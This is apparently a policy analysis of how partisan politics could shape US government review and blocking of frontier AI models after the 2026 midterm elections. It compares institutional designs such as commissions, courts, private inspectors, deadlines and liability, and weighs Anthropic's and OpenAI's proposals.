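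Restraint can last in this game if β is at least 1 − δ*q*, where δ is the weight each group gives to the next term compared with this one, and *q* is the weaker group's chance of winning. If δ is 0.9 and the groups are evenly matched, restraint needs a β of at least 0.55. If one group wins four times in five, the minimum rises to 0.82, because the stronger group has little reason to fear retaliation. The same reasoning suggests that two evenly matched parties might refrain from exploiting a review power even without a statute, provided that each can see what the other does with it, which is difficult when reviews are secret.

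De Figueiredo then lets each group protect its programme permanently, but protection makes the programme work less well. If that loss is small, both groups protect their programmes, and if it is very large, neither does. In between, only the weaker group, which usually loses elections, protects its programme, since it may not get another chance. This corrects Moe, who thought that uncertainty about elections was itself the reason for protection. American presidential elections have recently been close, so the model suggests that the parties are likely to make the same choice about protecting AI review. Predicting which choice would require an estimate of how much less effective protection would make the review.

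### How long do agencies last?

*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) finds that agencies insulated from the president tend to last longer. Lewis used the official government manual to follow 423 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Of these, 250 (59%) had ended by the end of 1997, and the median agency lasted ten years. He then estimated how several kinds of protection from the president affected an agency's lifespan, controlling for its function, its size and the politics when it was created.

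| Protection | Estimated chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|
| Created by statute | 20 to 30 percentage points higher than if created by the executive |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | About 60%, against 20% |
| Limits on how many appointees come from one party | More than twice as high |
| Fixed terms for appointees | About 35%, against 25% |

Lewis thinks insulated agencies last partly because they stay closer to what Congress wants, so fewer members try to abolish them. The results for fixed terms and party balance offer some support for this, since those protections do little to make abolition harder. But the result for fixed terms is weak (an estimate of 0.43 with a standard error of 0.33). Many agencies also had several protections at once, so their effects are hard to separate. And Congress may insulate the agencies it already values most, which Lewis's controls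 only partly account for.

In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, an earlier analysis of almost the same data, Lewis (2002) found that an agency's risk of ending in a given year was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency began. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by the executive.

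The Commerce Department's testing centre has none of the protections in the table, so by these measures it ought to be fragile. Surviving its first years may not make it much safer, because *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) questions the old rule that the longer an agency lasts, the less likely it is to be terminated. Yet the centre has survived one change of party, and Lewis would not count its new names as endings, since he excludes agencies that were simply renamed.

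For people who worry about the review power, the end of an agency may also matter less than it seems. Lewis measured how long organisations lasted, rather than functions, because the government rarely gives up a function it has taken on. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a new board to do the commission's remaining work. If a president closed the testing centre, the NSA could take over its cyber tests.

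A government function can lose its independence when it is moved to another agency. In the 1950s President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and gave its work to two other agencies. The bureau had angered members of Congress with its forecasts of cotton prices and southern conservatives with a survey in Mississippi. A government that dislikes its AI testers' findings could similarly assign the tests to other people.

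### Do emergency powers only grow?

Lewis's results suggest that governments sometimes give back powers they take in a crisis. Agencies that were meant to be temporary, or that dealt with a particular war or economic crisis, lasted about a fifth as long as otherwise similar ones. In an earlier example, the US Railroad Administration ran the country's railways during the First World War, and the government returned them to their owners in 1920. But the law that provided for their return also gave the Interstate Commerce Commission more control over what railways could charge, so part of the increase in federal power remained.

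Congress has also let presidents' powers expire. In 1970 a Democratic Congress gave President Nixon the power to control wages and prices, a power he said he did not want. He used it the following year, and Congress let it lapse in 1974. For much of the period from 1945 to 1984, presidents could reorganise agencies by sending Congress a plan that took effect unless Congress objected. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not block executive action without passing a law, and the reorganisation power then lapsed.

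Congress has even abolished a licensing system. The Civil Aeronautics Board used to decide which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress began phasing out those powers in 1978, and the board closed in 1985. But airlines still need the government's safety approval, and AI review is more like that power than like the control of routes and fares.

Export controls show how a power can outlast the law behind it. When the main export-control statute expired in 2001, President Bush declared a national emergency and kept the controls in force under a different law. He and his successors renewed the emergency every year until 2018, when Congress passed a new statute with no expiry date. The Commerce Department used this system to impose its controls on Fable and Mythos.

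Emergencies have proved hard to end. In 1976 Congress cancelled the powers that presidents were still drawing from old emergencies, one of which dated from 1933. It also gave itself the right to end future emergencies by a majority vote of both houses. Since the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling, Congress has also needed the president's signature, or two thirds of each house to override a veto. When both houses voted in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has lasted for decades because presidents of both parties have renewed it.

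These well-known cases cannot show how often powers lapse, but they suggest why some end and others continue. Nixon's wage and price controls ended because Congress would have had to vote to keep them. The border emergency continued because Congress needed a two-thirds vote to override Trump's veto. Neither Trump's order on AI review nor the 2018 export statute has an expiry date, so his successor can keep both powers by doing nothing.

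## What did the 2026 midterm elections change?

Democrats won the House and the Senate in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 and will control Congress from January 2027. Congress could rewrite both powers by passing a law, but Trump keeps his veto, and his command of the agencies that review AI models, until January 2029.

By 3 December the Associated Press had called 260 House seats for Democrats and 173 for Republicans (Commander, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*, 2026). Louisiana will fill the remaining two seats in run-off elections on 12 December (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats, including two held by senators who caucus with them (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026).

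Democrats won the largest House majority that any party has had since the 1990 elections. In Lee's *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (2026), the political scientist Michele Swers says that small groups can have a lot of influence when a majority is narrow. But Democratic leaders will be able to lose the votes of 42 of their own members and still pass a bill.

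### How much did AI matter?

Candidates from both parties campaigned on AI. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists their themes as job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. None of these themes involves reviewing models before release.

Data centres were the most visible AI issue. They were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one, and large majorities opposed building one in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all promised to be tough on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations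 ahead* (2026).

It is harder to say how many votes this changed. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but some would have done so anyway, and most Republicans also opposed a local data centre yet voted for their own party. A Hart Research poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, but the advocacy group Climate Power publicised it (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). The Associated Press attributed the result to anger over high prices and the Iran war, and to concern about corruption, in a report carried by ABC News (*Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026).

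As a campaign issue, AI probably helped Democrats in some places without deciding the election. Even there, the result isn't a mandate for or against model review, because a voter worried that a data centre will raise her electricity bill may have no opinion on who should decide whether a model is safe.

### The AI industry's campaign money

Two rival networks of super PACs spent money to influence AI policy. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules instead of state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing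 from Anthropic. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

They spent about $23 million, more than a quarter of the total, on one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a victory for light regulation.

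Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race in the general election. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. Republicans had such a bad year that these losses are weak evidence of what voters thought of AI regulation.

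White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) gives a larger total of $250 million, including about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. The AI and cryptocurrency industries' super PACs were on the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote, according to White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

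The donations may affect model review more than they affected the election. Officials now know which network Anthropic backed and which one OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed, and the study of tariff exemptions found that companies' donations predicted how officials treated them. A president of either party therefore has another possible reason to favour or punish a developer, and companies have another reason to suspect bias when a review is delayed for legitimate reasons. But both networks support candidates from each party, and Brockman's donations were his own rather than OpenAI's.

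### What happened to the bills before the vote?

Three senators made the most ambitious attempt at a law: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft covered only the most advanced models. According to Stan's September summary of a Reuters report, developers would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

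The senators had not published a text, and the reported terms came from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. If the terms are accurate, a developer would have a clearer route to court than Anthropic had in June, when Commerce used a law that exempts most of its decisions from ordinary review. How much that helped would depend on whether the model stayed off the market during the case and which side had the burden of proof.

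The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz said any markup, the meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and January.

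On the same day, Cruz blocked a bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, to create an AI Safety Board. Warner's bill would have allowed 45 days of access to models, 50% longer than the maximum under Trump's June order.

The White House's voluntary accord also dates from that day. Because it is voluntary, it gives officials no new legal power over developers, and it does not limit officials' existing powers, including export controls.

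Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors have to start again. This gives Republicans a reason to finish a bill in December, while they still control the committees, and Democrats a reason to wait a few weeks and write their own.

### Who will write the next bills?

When the Senate changes hands, Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell of Washington, its senior Democrat, is in line to replace him. In 2024 she, another Democrat and two Republicans proposed a law to make the government's AI testing centre permanent and keep its tests voluntary. The committee approved the bill, but the full Senate never voted on it. Such a law would make the centre harder to close, but would not by itself stop a commerce secretary from sending another export-control letter.

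Two House Democrats to watch are Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and Ted Lieu of California. In 2022 Trahan proposed a new bureau within the Federal Trade Commission to oversee large online platforms. Lieu was an early supporter of a dedicated AI agency, but in 2023 he proposed that a commission with equal numbers of Democratic and Republican appointees first study how to regulate AI. He and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, later led a House task force on AI.

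Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed a new agency. His plan is the closest to the federal AI department that David Sacks predicted after the election. But a new agency would have power over model releases or outputs only if Congress wrote it into the law.

### How many votes would a law need?

The Senate needs 60 votes to end debate on most bills. Overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The table assumes that every Democrat supports the bill and counts only the 260 House seats Democrats have already won.

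| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If Democrats win both Louisiana run-offs, they will need the votes of 28 House Republicans, instead of 30, to override a veto. That is still about one in six House Republicans, and they would also need a quarter of the Republicans in the Senate.

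Senate Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule by a simple majority. They could then send Trump a bill without Republican votes, but he could still veto it.

The next Congress can therefore give Trump a power much more easily than it can limit one he has. If he wants a statutory power to block models, Democrats and four Republican senators are enough to give it to him. If he vetoes a deadline for reviewers or a limit on export controls, its supporters need 11 Republican senators and 30 Republican representatives to override his veto. He might sign a compromise that combined a new power with limits, but he could refuse until Congress weakened the limits.

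Congress could make limits on AI review harder for Trump to veto by adding them to a bill he needs, such as the annual defence bill. He vetoed that bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects social media companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term. Many Republicans defied him over military pay and equipment, but a bill about AI review alone would probably attract fewer.

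### Who would use a power that Congress creates in 2027?

If Trump signed a bill on 1 July 2027 that let the government block models, he would hold the power for about 18 months. The winner of the 2028 election would then have it for four years. Democrats in Congress would be giving the power to a president they distrust in the hope that their own candidate succeeded him. Republicans would be giving it to a president they support, but a Democrat might hold it for the next four years.

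In the earlier model, a party gained 1 from discretion while it held the presidency and lost 2 while its rival did. If those amounts are per year, Republicans gain 1.5 during Trump's 18 months and Democrats lose 3. If each party has an even chance of winning in 2028, each can expect to lose 0.5 a year over the following four-year term, or 2 in total. Democrats therefore expect to lose 5 overall and Republicans 0.5, so both should prefer strict rules, though for Republicans it is close.

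With these invented values, Republicans in Congress would prefer discretion if they thought they had more than a 54% chance of keeping the presidency. Democrats would need to be about 92% sure of winning it. As Trump's term nears its end, Republicans have less to gain from his discretion, so a bill in 2028 should be easier for them to accept than one in 2027. But Trump can veto a bill, and he is the one certain to have that discretion for 18 months.

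The midterms may have made Republicans more pessimistic about 2028, which should make limits on the next president more attractive to them. But midterms are a poor guide to the next presidential election. Democrats lost the House in heavy defeats in 1994 and 2010, and their president won re-election two years later both times. After Republicans lost it in 2006 and 2018, they also lost the next presidential election. Either party would be wrong to design the law as if it knew who will use it.

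Democrats could also be less willing to compromise if they expect to win the presidency in 2028. They may prefer to investigate Trump's officials for two years and then write a law under a Democratic president. They would not have to worry about a veto then, but they would also have less reason to include strict limits. If they offered to pass limits now that would also bind a Democratic president, that would be better evidence that they object to the power itself and not just to Trump having it.

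Statements since the election show little of this reasoning. ABC News reports that Democrats are planning early votes on Medicaid and health-insurance tax credits. Tom Suozzi, a centrist Democrat from New York, suggested that the party spend 75% of its time on the cost of living and 25% on holding the administration to account. Democrats do say that Congress should check presidential power, but their plans include investigating how Trump and his family became richer, so their concern is much broader than AI.

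People who did talk about AI mostly argued about how much regulation to expect. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", while Sacks warned of a new department run by Democrats. His warning reflects a fear of losing power, but it has led him to oppose the department rather than propose limits on the powers a Democratic president would inherit even without it. WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda. If it is, the first bills will show whether either party has considered how the next administration could use those powers.

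### What can Congress do without a new law?

House and Senate committees do not need Trump's consent to hold hearings or issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. While Democrats were in the minority, they could ask questions but usually could not compel answers. Still, a Democrat's question at the July hearing led the head of export controls to link the June order to his powers over developers.

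WilmerHale expects the new majorities to ask the Commerce Department whether politics or industry pressure affected its decisions on AI chip exports. It also expects them to ask what CAISI is testing and how changes in leadership and staff have affected its independence. Lawmakers will probably ask the Department of War how its relationships with frontier developers influenced what it bought. They will probably also ask CISA how it is coping with staff and budget cuts.

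Officials can defy a subpoena, and the government's lawyers may support them. Congress can then ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department answers to the president. Congress can also sue, which is slow. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he didn't testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office. A similar delay over AI review would last beyond January 2029.

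The developers may be a better source. They have their emails with officials and records of when a test began and what changes the government requested. Even a company that is afraid to complain could hand over this evidence under subpoena and truthfully say that it had no choice. House Republicans obtained Facebook's emails about the Biden administration by subpoena. The unpublished framework may be harder to get from companies, because they have had to rely largely on memory of it.

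Committees could ask several developers for the same records and compare how officials had treated each developer. They could also ask the Government Accountability Office to make the comparison, as Congress did over Plan B. Members with access to classified information could read the benchmark and the test scores in private. They might then learn that officials had treated two similar models differently but be unable to show the public the evidence.

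More scrutiny could make developers less open with the government. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that follows this advice may promise less, or put less in writing when it deals with testers.

### Money and nominations

Congress also decides how agencies may spend money. The new majorities will write the spending bills for the fiscal year that begins on 1 October 2027. They could add a rider, a condition that bars an agency from using its funds for a particular purpose, such as delaying a model because of its political answers. Since 2014 Congress has used a rider to stop the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. In 2016 an appeals court let defendants use that rider to challenge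 federal prosecutions.

A spending bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, but he has more reason to sign it than an ordinary bill, because parts of the government shut down without funding. Democrats would also share the blame for a shutdown, so they could not threaten one over every dispute. A rider also normally has to be renewed each year, so a later Congress could drop it.

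Extra money would help CAISSI only if the administration spent it. In 2025 Trump withheld about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved, and the Supreme Court let him keep withholding it while a lawsuit continued. Congress could instead cut CAISSI's budget, but that might weaken the civilian testers without affecting the NSA's benchmark or the commerce secretary's power over exports.

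A simple majority of the Senate can refuse to confirm a new commerce secretary, for example, unless the nominee promises to publish the criteria for restricting a model. But a promise made at a hearing is not legally binding, and a president can often put an acting official in the job for months while a nomination waits.

Democrats could misuse these powers as well. WilmerHale expects questions about companies' donations to Trump's White House ballroom, and possibly about bias in their models' answers. A committee could properly use a subpoena to find out whether a donor received an easier safety review. But repeatedly summoning the executives of a company whose chatbot gives answers Democrats dislike could be an attempt to change those answers, like the pressure Republicans accused Biden's officials of putting on Facebook. A committee can take up months of executives' time and damage a company's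 reputation, though it cannot hold back a model. The company usually could not sue the committee's members, because the Constitution protects them from lawsuits over their legislative work.

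## Which designs would make partisan use harder, and at what cost?

Congressional committees mostly discover abuse after it has happened. To prevent it, Congress could change who decides whether to hold back a model, what they may consider, or whether anyone has to approve models at all. Most of these changes would reduce safety, because a rule that stops a president from holding back a critic's harmless model may also stop officials from holding back a dangerous one.

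### Could a commission resist the president?

Congress used to protect regulators from presidents by putting them on commissions. Members usually came from both parties and served fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court had allowed this since 1935. It reversed its position on 29 June 2026 in Trump v. Slaughter, ruling six to three that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the commission, had sued after Trump fired her.

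Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that people who exercise executive power must answer to the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority counts making rules for private companies, deciding cases against them and suing them on the government's behalf as executive power. A commission that could block AI models would do at least one of these things. A president could therefore almost certainly dismiss members who refused to block a critic's model.

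An AI commission is unlikely to qualify for an exception to the Slaughter ruling, which let Trump fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission. On the same day, the Court ruled for a member of the Federal Reserve's board whom Trump had tried to remove. The Congressional Research Service attributes this to the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which a new agency would lack. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, reports that the Court ruled more narrowly, because the administration had not let her argue her case. Roberts mentioned the Federal Reserve and the regular federal courts as examples of offices that do not necessarily have executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

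Voting rules may still make partisan use harder. Suppose an AI commission has five members, at most three from one party, and needs four votes to hold back a model. The president's three allies would need a vote from the opposition. If he fired both opposition members, he would still have only three votes, and the Senate would have to confirm any replacements. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, though after Slaughter someone might challenge the limit on members from one party.

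Much would depend on what happens when the commission cannot act. If developers may launch unless it objects, a commission with too few members could not block any model, even a dangerous one. If developers need its permission, the president could stop all launches by firing two members. Even a full commission might be slow, and when it failed to stop a dangerous model, each party could blame the other.

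Congress could also set up its own testing office. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). Such an office could test models and publish the results, as the Government Accountability Office publishes its audits. It could not order a company to do anything, because the Court does not let officials who answer to Congress enforce the law.

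### Would judges or private inspectors do better?

Senator Ted Cruz has suggested giving the decision to judges, whom a president cannot fire. If officials needed a court order to hold back a model, they would have to produce evidence before the developer lost any customers. Under that rule, Anthropic could have kept selling Fable in June while the Commerce Department tried to convince a judge that the jailbreak was dangerous.

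Judges know little about hacking or pathogens, but they can appoint experts to advise them. Combining a fair hearing with speed and secrecy is harder. The federal court that approves surveillance of suspected spies usually hears only from the government, and it has approved the great majority of requests. A court for AI models would need to hear from the developer, or at least from a lawyer with a security clearance who represents the developer. A judge also can't act until someone brings a case, so this design would do little to stop officials from ignoring the danger from a political ally's model.

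Other proposals rely on private inspectors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess how they control catastrophic risks. It would cover companies that, over the previous three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The inspectors would report at least every six months.

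Private inspectors might limit the White House's influence over reviews, but Sexton warns that they could become rubber stamps because the developers would be paying them. That would be industry capture. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to grade mortgage securities and they gave top grades to many that later failed. The FRONTIER Act would also protect inspectors from almost all lawsuits over disasters involving models they had assessed, which would remove one reason for them to be strict.

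The inspectors would not be very independent of the president either. The commerce secretary would appoint the official who licenses them, and that official would have to revoke an inspector's licence if new technology made their methods obsolete. An inspector who defended a model made by one of the president's critics might worry about how the official would interpret that rule.

The inspectors also could not block a model themselves, since that decision would stay with the commerce secretary. Congress probably could not give them the final decision instead, because the Supreme Court has long objected to laws that let private companies regulate others without government supervision.

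Government testers would avoid some of the problems with private inspection. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could assess models faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch. Sexton adds that private inspectors would find it harder to get classified information. But government testers would be easier for a president to influence.

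### What should reviewers be allowed to consider?

A president who dislikes a chatbot's answers about him will find it harder to punish its developer if officials may act only on a short list of dangers. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only three ways a model could do this: helping to make or release a weapon, such as a biological or cyber weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; and escaping control.

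Mark Warner's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) is much broader. It covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to "national security, national economic security, or public health or safety". That definition only determines which models testers may examine. If officials could block models on the same grounds, a Democrat might say that a chatbot's doubts about vaccines endangered public health, or a Republican that its answers about immigration endangered national security.

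Congress could go further and forbid reviewers to test a model's political answers or ask for changes to them. A developer that received such a request would then have a simple legal case. The ban would need careful wording, because some dangerous uses of AI are political. For example, officials may want to know whether a model can run thousands of fake accounts to deceive voters. They could test its ability to run the accounts without judging the messages, but they might then miss an unusually persuasive model.

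Requiring models to be neutral would lead to the kind of judgement that the ban is meant to prevent, because somebody in the government would have to decide which answers were neutral. Senator Marsha Blackburn has proposed that federal agencies buy only models that meet several standards, including "ideological neutrality", according to MeriTalk.

Under narrow criteria, officials could still exaggerate a real danger, and the criteria may omit a new one. Officials therefore need a way to update the criteria, which they could also abuse. Khan notes that changes to binding rules normally need public comment and a reasoned explanation, which limit industry's influence and let companies plan. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise, but not lower, the levels of computing power, revenue and spending at which its duties apply. They would have to take comments and wait at least 180 days before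 a change took effect. They could not use this power to bring a critic under the rules, but they could use it to exempt an ally, though only slowly and publicly.

### Deadlines, records and expiry dates

Merger law sets a deadline for government review, which AI review lacks. Companies planning a large merger usually notify the government and wait 30 days, and may then go ahead unless officials request more information or persuade a court to stop them. OpenAI proposed a similar system for AI in June 2026. Under its plan, the government's testing centre would have to examine every frontier model before release but could not block one, and the developer could launch if the centre missed its deadline.

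Khan observes that OpenAI's requirement would be only as strong as the centre's capacity to test. A president could let his allies avoid scrutiny by cutting the centre's budget until it missed every deadline. Sexton wants Congress to authorise at least $100 million a year for the centre, several times what it has now. Officials could also evade a deadline by repeatedly calling a developer's application incomplete, so the law would have to specify when the review period begins.

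Deadlines can also make honest reviewers careless. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that medicines the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed some of their data.

Congress could also require officials to log every contact with the White House about a particular model, with the date, the people involved and any request. The log should go to the Government Accountability Office rather than only to the department's inspector general, because a president can fire inspectors general, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025. Some officials would leave calls out, but a colleague's testimony could later expose them. Presidents would probably resist revealing what their advisers had said, so a list of dates, names and requests would be easier to defend than full notes.

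Expiry dates would force officials to justify a restriction again. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final order against a model would last 90 days, and the commerce secretary could renew it repeatedly if he made a new finding each time. Congress could also put an expiry date on the power itself. If it expired in June 2029, the next president would have to ask Congress, within five months of taking office, to renew it. A disagreement in Congress could leave the country without a way to stop a dangerous model.

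The Center for American Progress suggests letting Congress override restrictions on models, whichever power the president used to impose them. But a president could veto an override passed as an ordinary bill. A better design would end each restriction after, say, 60 days unless Congress passed a law to extend it. The president would sign an extension of his own restriction, so the outcome would depend on the vote in Congress. Under current Senate rules, 41 senators could block an extension, which would protect a developer restricted for criticizing the president but could also lift the restriction on a dangerous model.

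None of these rules would help much if officials could still send an export-control letter. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any official, "including the President", to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Courts could not enforce a restriction imposed for that reason under another law. This may be the bill's best protection against partisan use, but officials could try to avoid it by giving a different reason, such as foreign spying. Congress could close that gap only by taking away powers that the government also uses against real spies.

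### What does Anthropic propose?

On 10 June 2026, two days before Lutnick's letter about Fable and Mythos, Anthropic (2026) published a plan that would let the government block dangerous models. The plan would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

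These companies would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would check the company's conclusions and publish a review. The government could then act if:

- the company had not completed or published the required reports;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
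- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the model's safeguards working.

The government could seek fines, stop the company from launching more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

Anthropic also lists several ways to prevent abuse, which lawmakers could combine. The agency might have to sue instead of giving orders itself. It might have to act only on the four grounds above, not on its own view of the danger, and to treat equally capable models alike. In an emergency, it could impose a restriction that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

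With all these limits in place, an official who wanted to punish a critic would need a reason that an evaluator or a company's own records could support. But the agency could not act on secret intelligence about a danger the evaluator had missed. The choice of evaluator would also matter. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and randomly assigning good ones to developers, so that companies cannot choose the most lenient. But if the president's appointees did the rating, they could influence the result.

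Anthropic has a financial interest in these rules. Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the rules. Investors may prefer a predictable law to surprise orders. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* suggests that even the June controls may have advanced Anthropic's strategy by setting a precedent for the licensing system that, according to the article, the company has always wanted. The size thresholds would exempt small start-ups, but a growing rival would face new costs just as it began to catch up.

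Anthropic was also in court against the Pentagon when it published the plan, so it had a strong reason to want limits on officials. Its interests on that point probably match the public's, but lawmakers should be more sceptical of its views on which companies should pay for evaluations.

### Could disclosure or lawsuits replace approval?

Officials cannot withhold approval that the law does not require. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying rules to large AI companies rather than to particular models. A company's annual spending on AI research, for example, could determine whether the rules apply.

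Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the computing power used to train a model is becoming a poor guide to what it can do. In 2024 OpenAI's small o1-mini was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models, but its training almost certainly used fewer than the 10²⁶ calculations at which a California bill would have applied. Training computation is also hard to count, because someone must decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to create artificial training data. Officials could use such decisions to bring a critic's model under the rules or exempt an ally's. A threshold based on a company's total spending would be harder to manipulate, but a small company with a dangerous model could escape the rules.

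These companies might have to publish their safety tests, the results and any serious incidents. Officials could still harass a critic by accusing it of leaving something out, but they could not delay its launch. But a company could truthfully disclose a serious danger and release the model anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other groups told senators in September that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits. Khan raises a similar problem with OpenAI's plan, in which developers would write their own reports and decide what to leave out.

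According to Constantin, David Sacks told developers in September to stop asking for an approval process, and would instead let injured people sue. Judges and juries would decide these cases after a model had caused harm, and the president could not choose who sued. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will apply strict liability to software, so victims will not have to prove that the maker was careless. In October a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers in the United States, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

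Sacks also argues that requiring approval would make the United States lose its lead over China. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that in July the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in blind tests of designing web pages and apps. American rules cannot stop a Chinese company from releasing a model for anyone to download. That is a good argument against long delays, but skill at web design is weak evidence that a model can hack. If an American model is well ahead at hacking, holding it back for a few weeks may still give defenders time to prepare.

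Liability works poorly for very large disasters because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a launch has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the launch is worthwhile for society only if its benefits exceed that. But a company worth $500 billion would expect to pay at most $500 million, so it would go ahead for a profit of $1 billion even if nobody else gained anything. Victims would also have to prove that the model had contributed to the disaster, which could be difficult after a biological attack.

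### A critic's model before an election

Suppose a company that has criticised the president plans to launch a model on 1 October 2028, and he wants to delay it until after the election on 7 November. Tests show no unusual danger. The table shows three systems he might face. The FRONTIER Act is a real bill. The commission is the hypothetical one described above, with a deadline added. The court system uses the strictest of Anthropic's options.

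| System | Who can hold back a model | What they need | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | His own finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The company can launch |
| Commission | Four of five commissioners | A failed test for a listed danger, within 30 days | The company can launch |
| Court | A judge, if the agency sues | One of the four grounds, such as a bad evaluation | The company can launch |

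Under the FRONTIER Act, the president could probably get his delay. The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order on 1 October, based only on a preliminary view that the model was an imminent danger. He could skip advance notice by stating in writing that the danger was too urgent. If the company asked for a hearing that day, the secretary or someone he chose would run it, and the secretary would have until 31 October to decide. The order would lapse seven days later, on election day.

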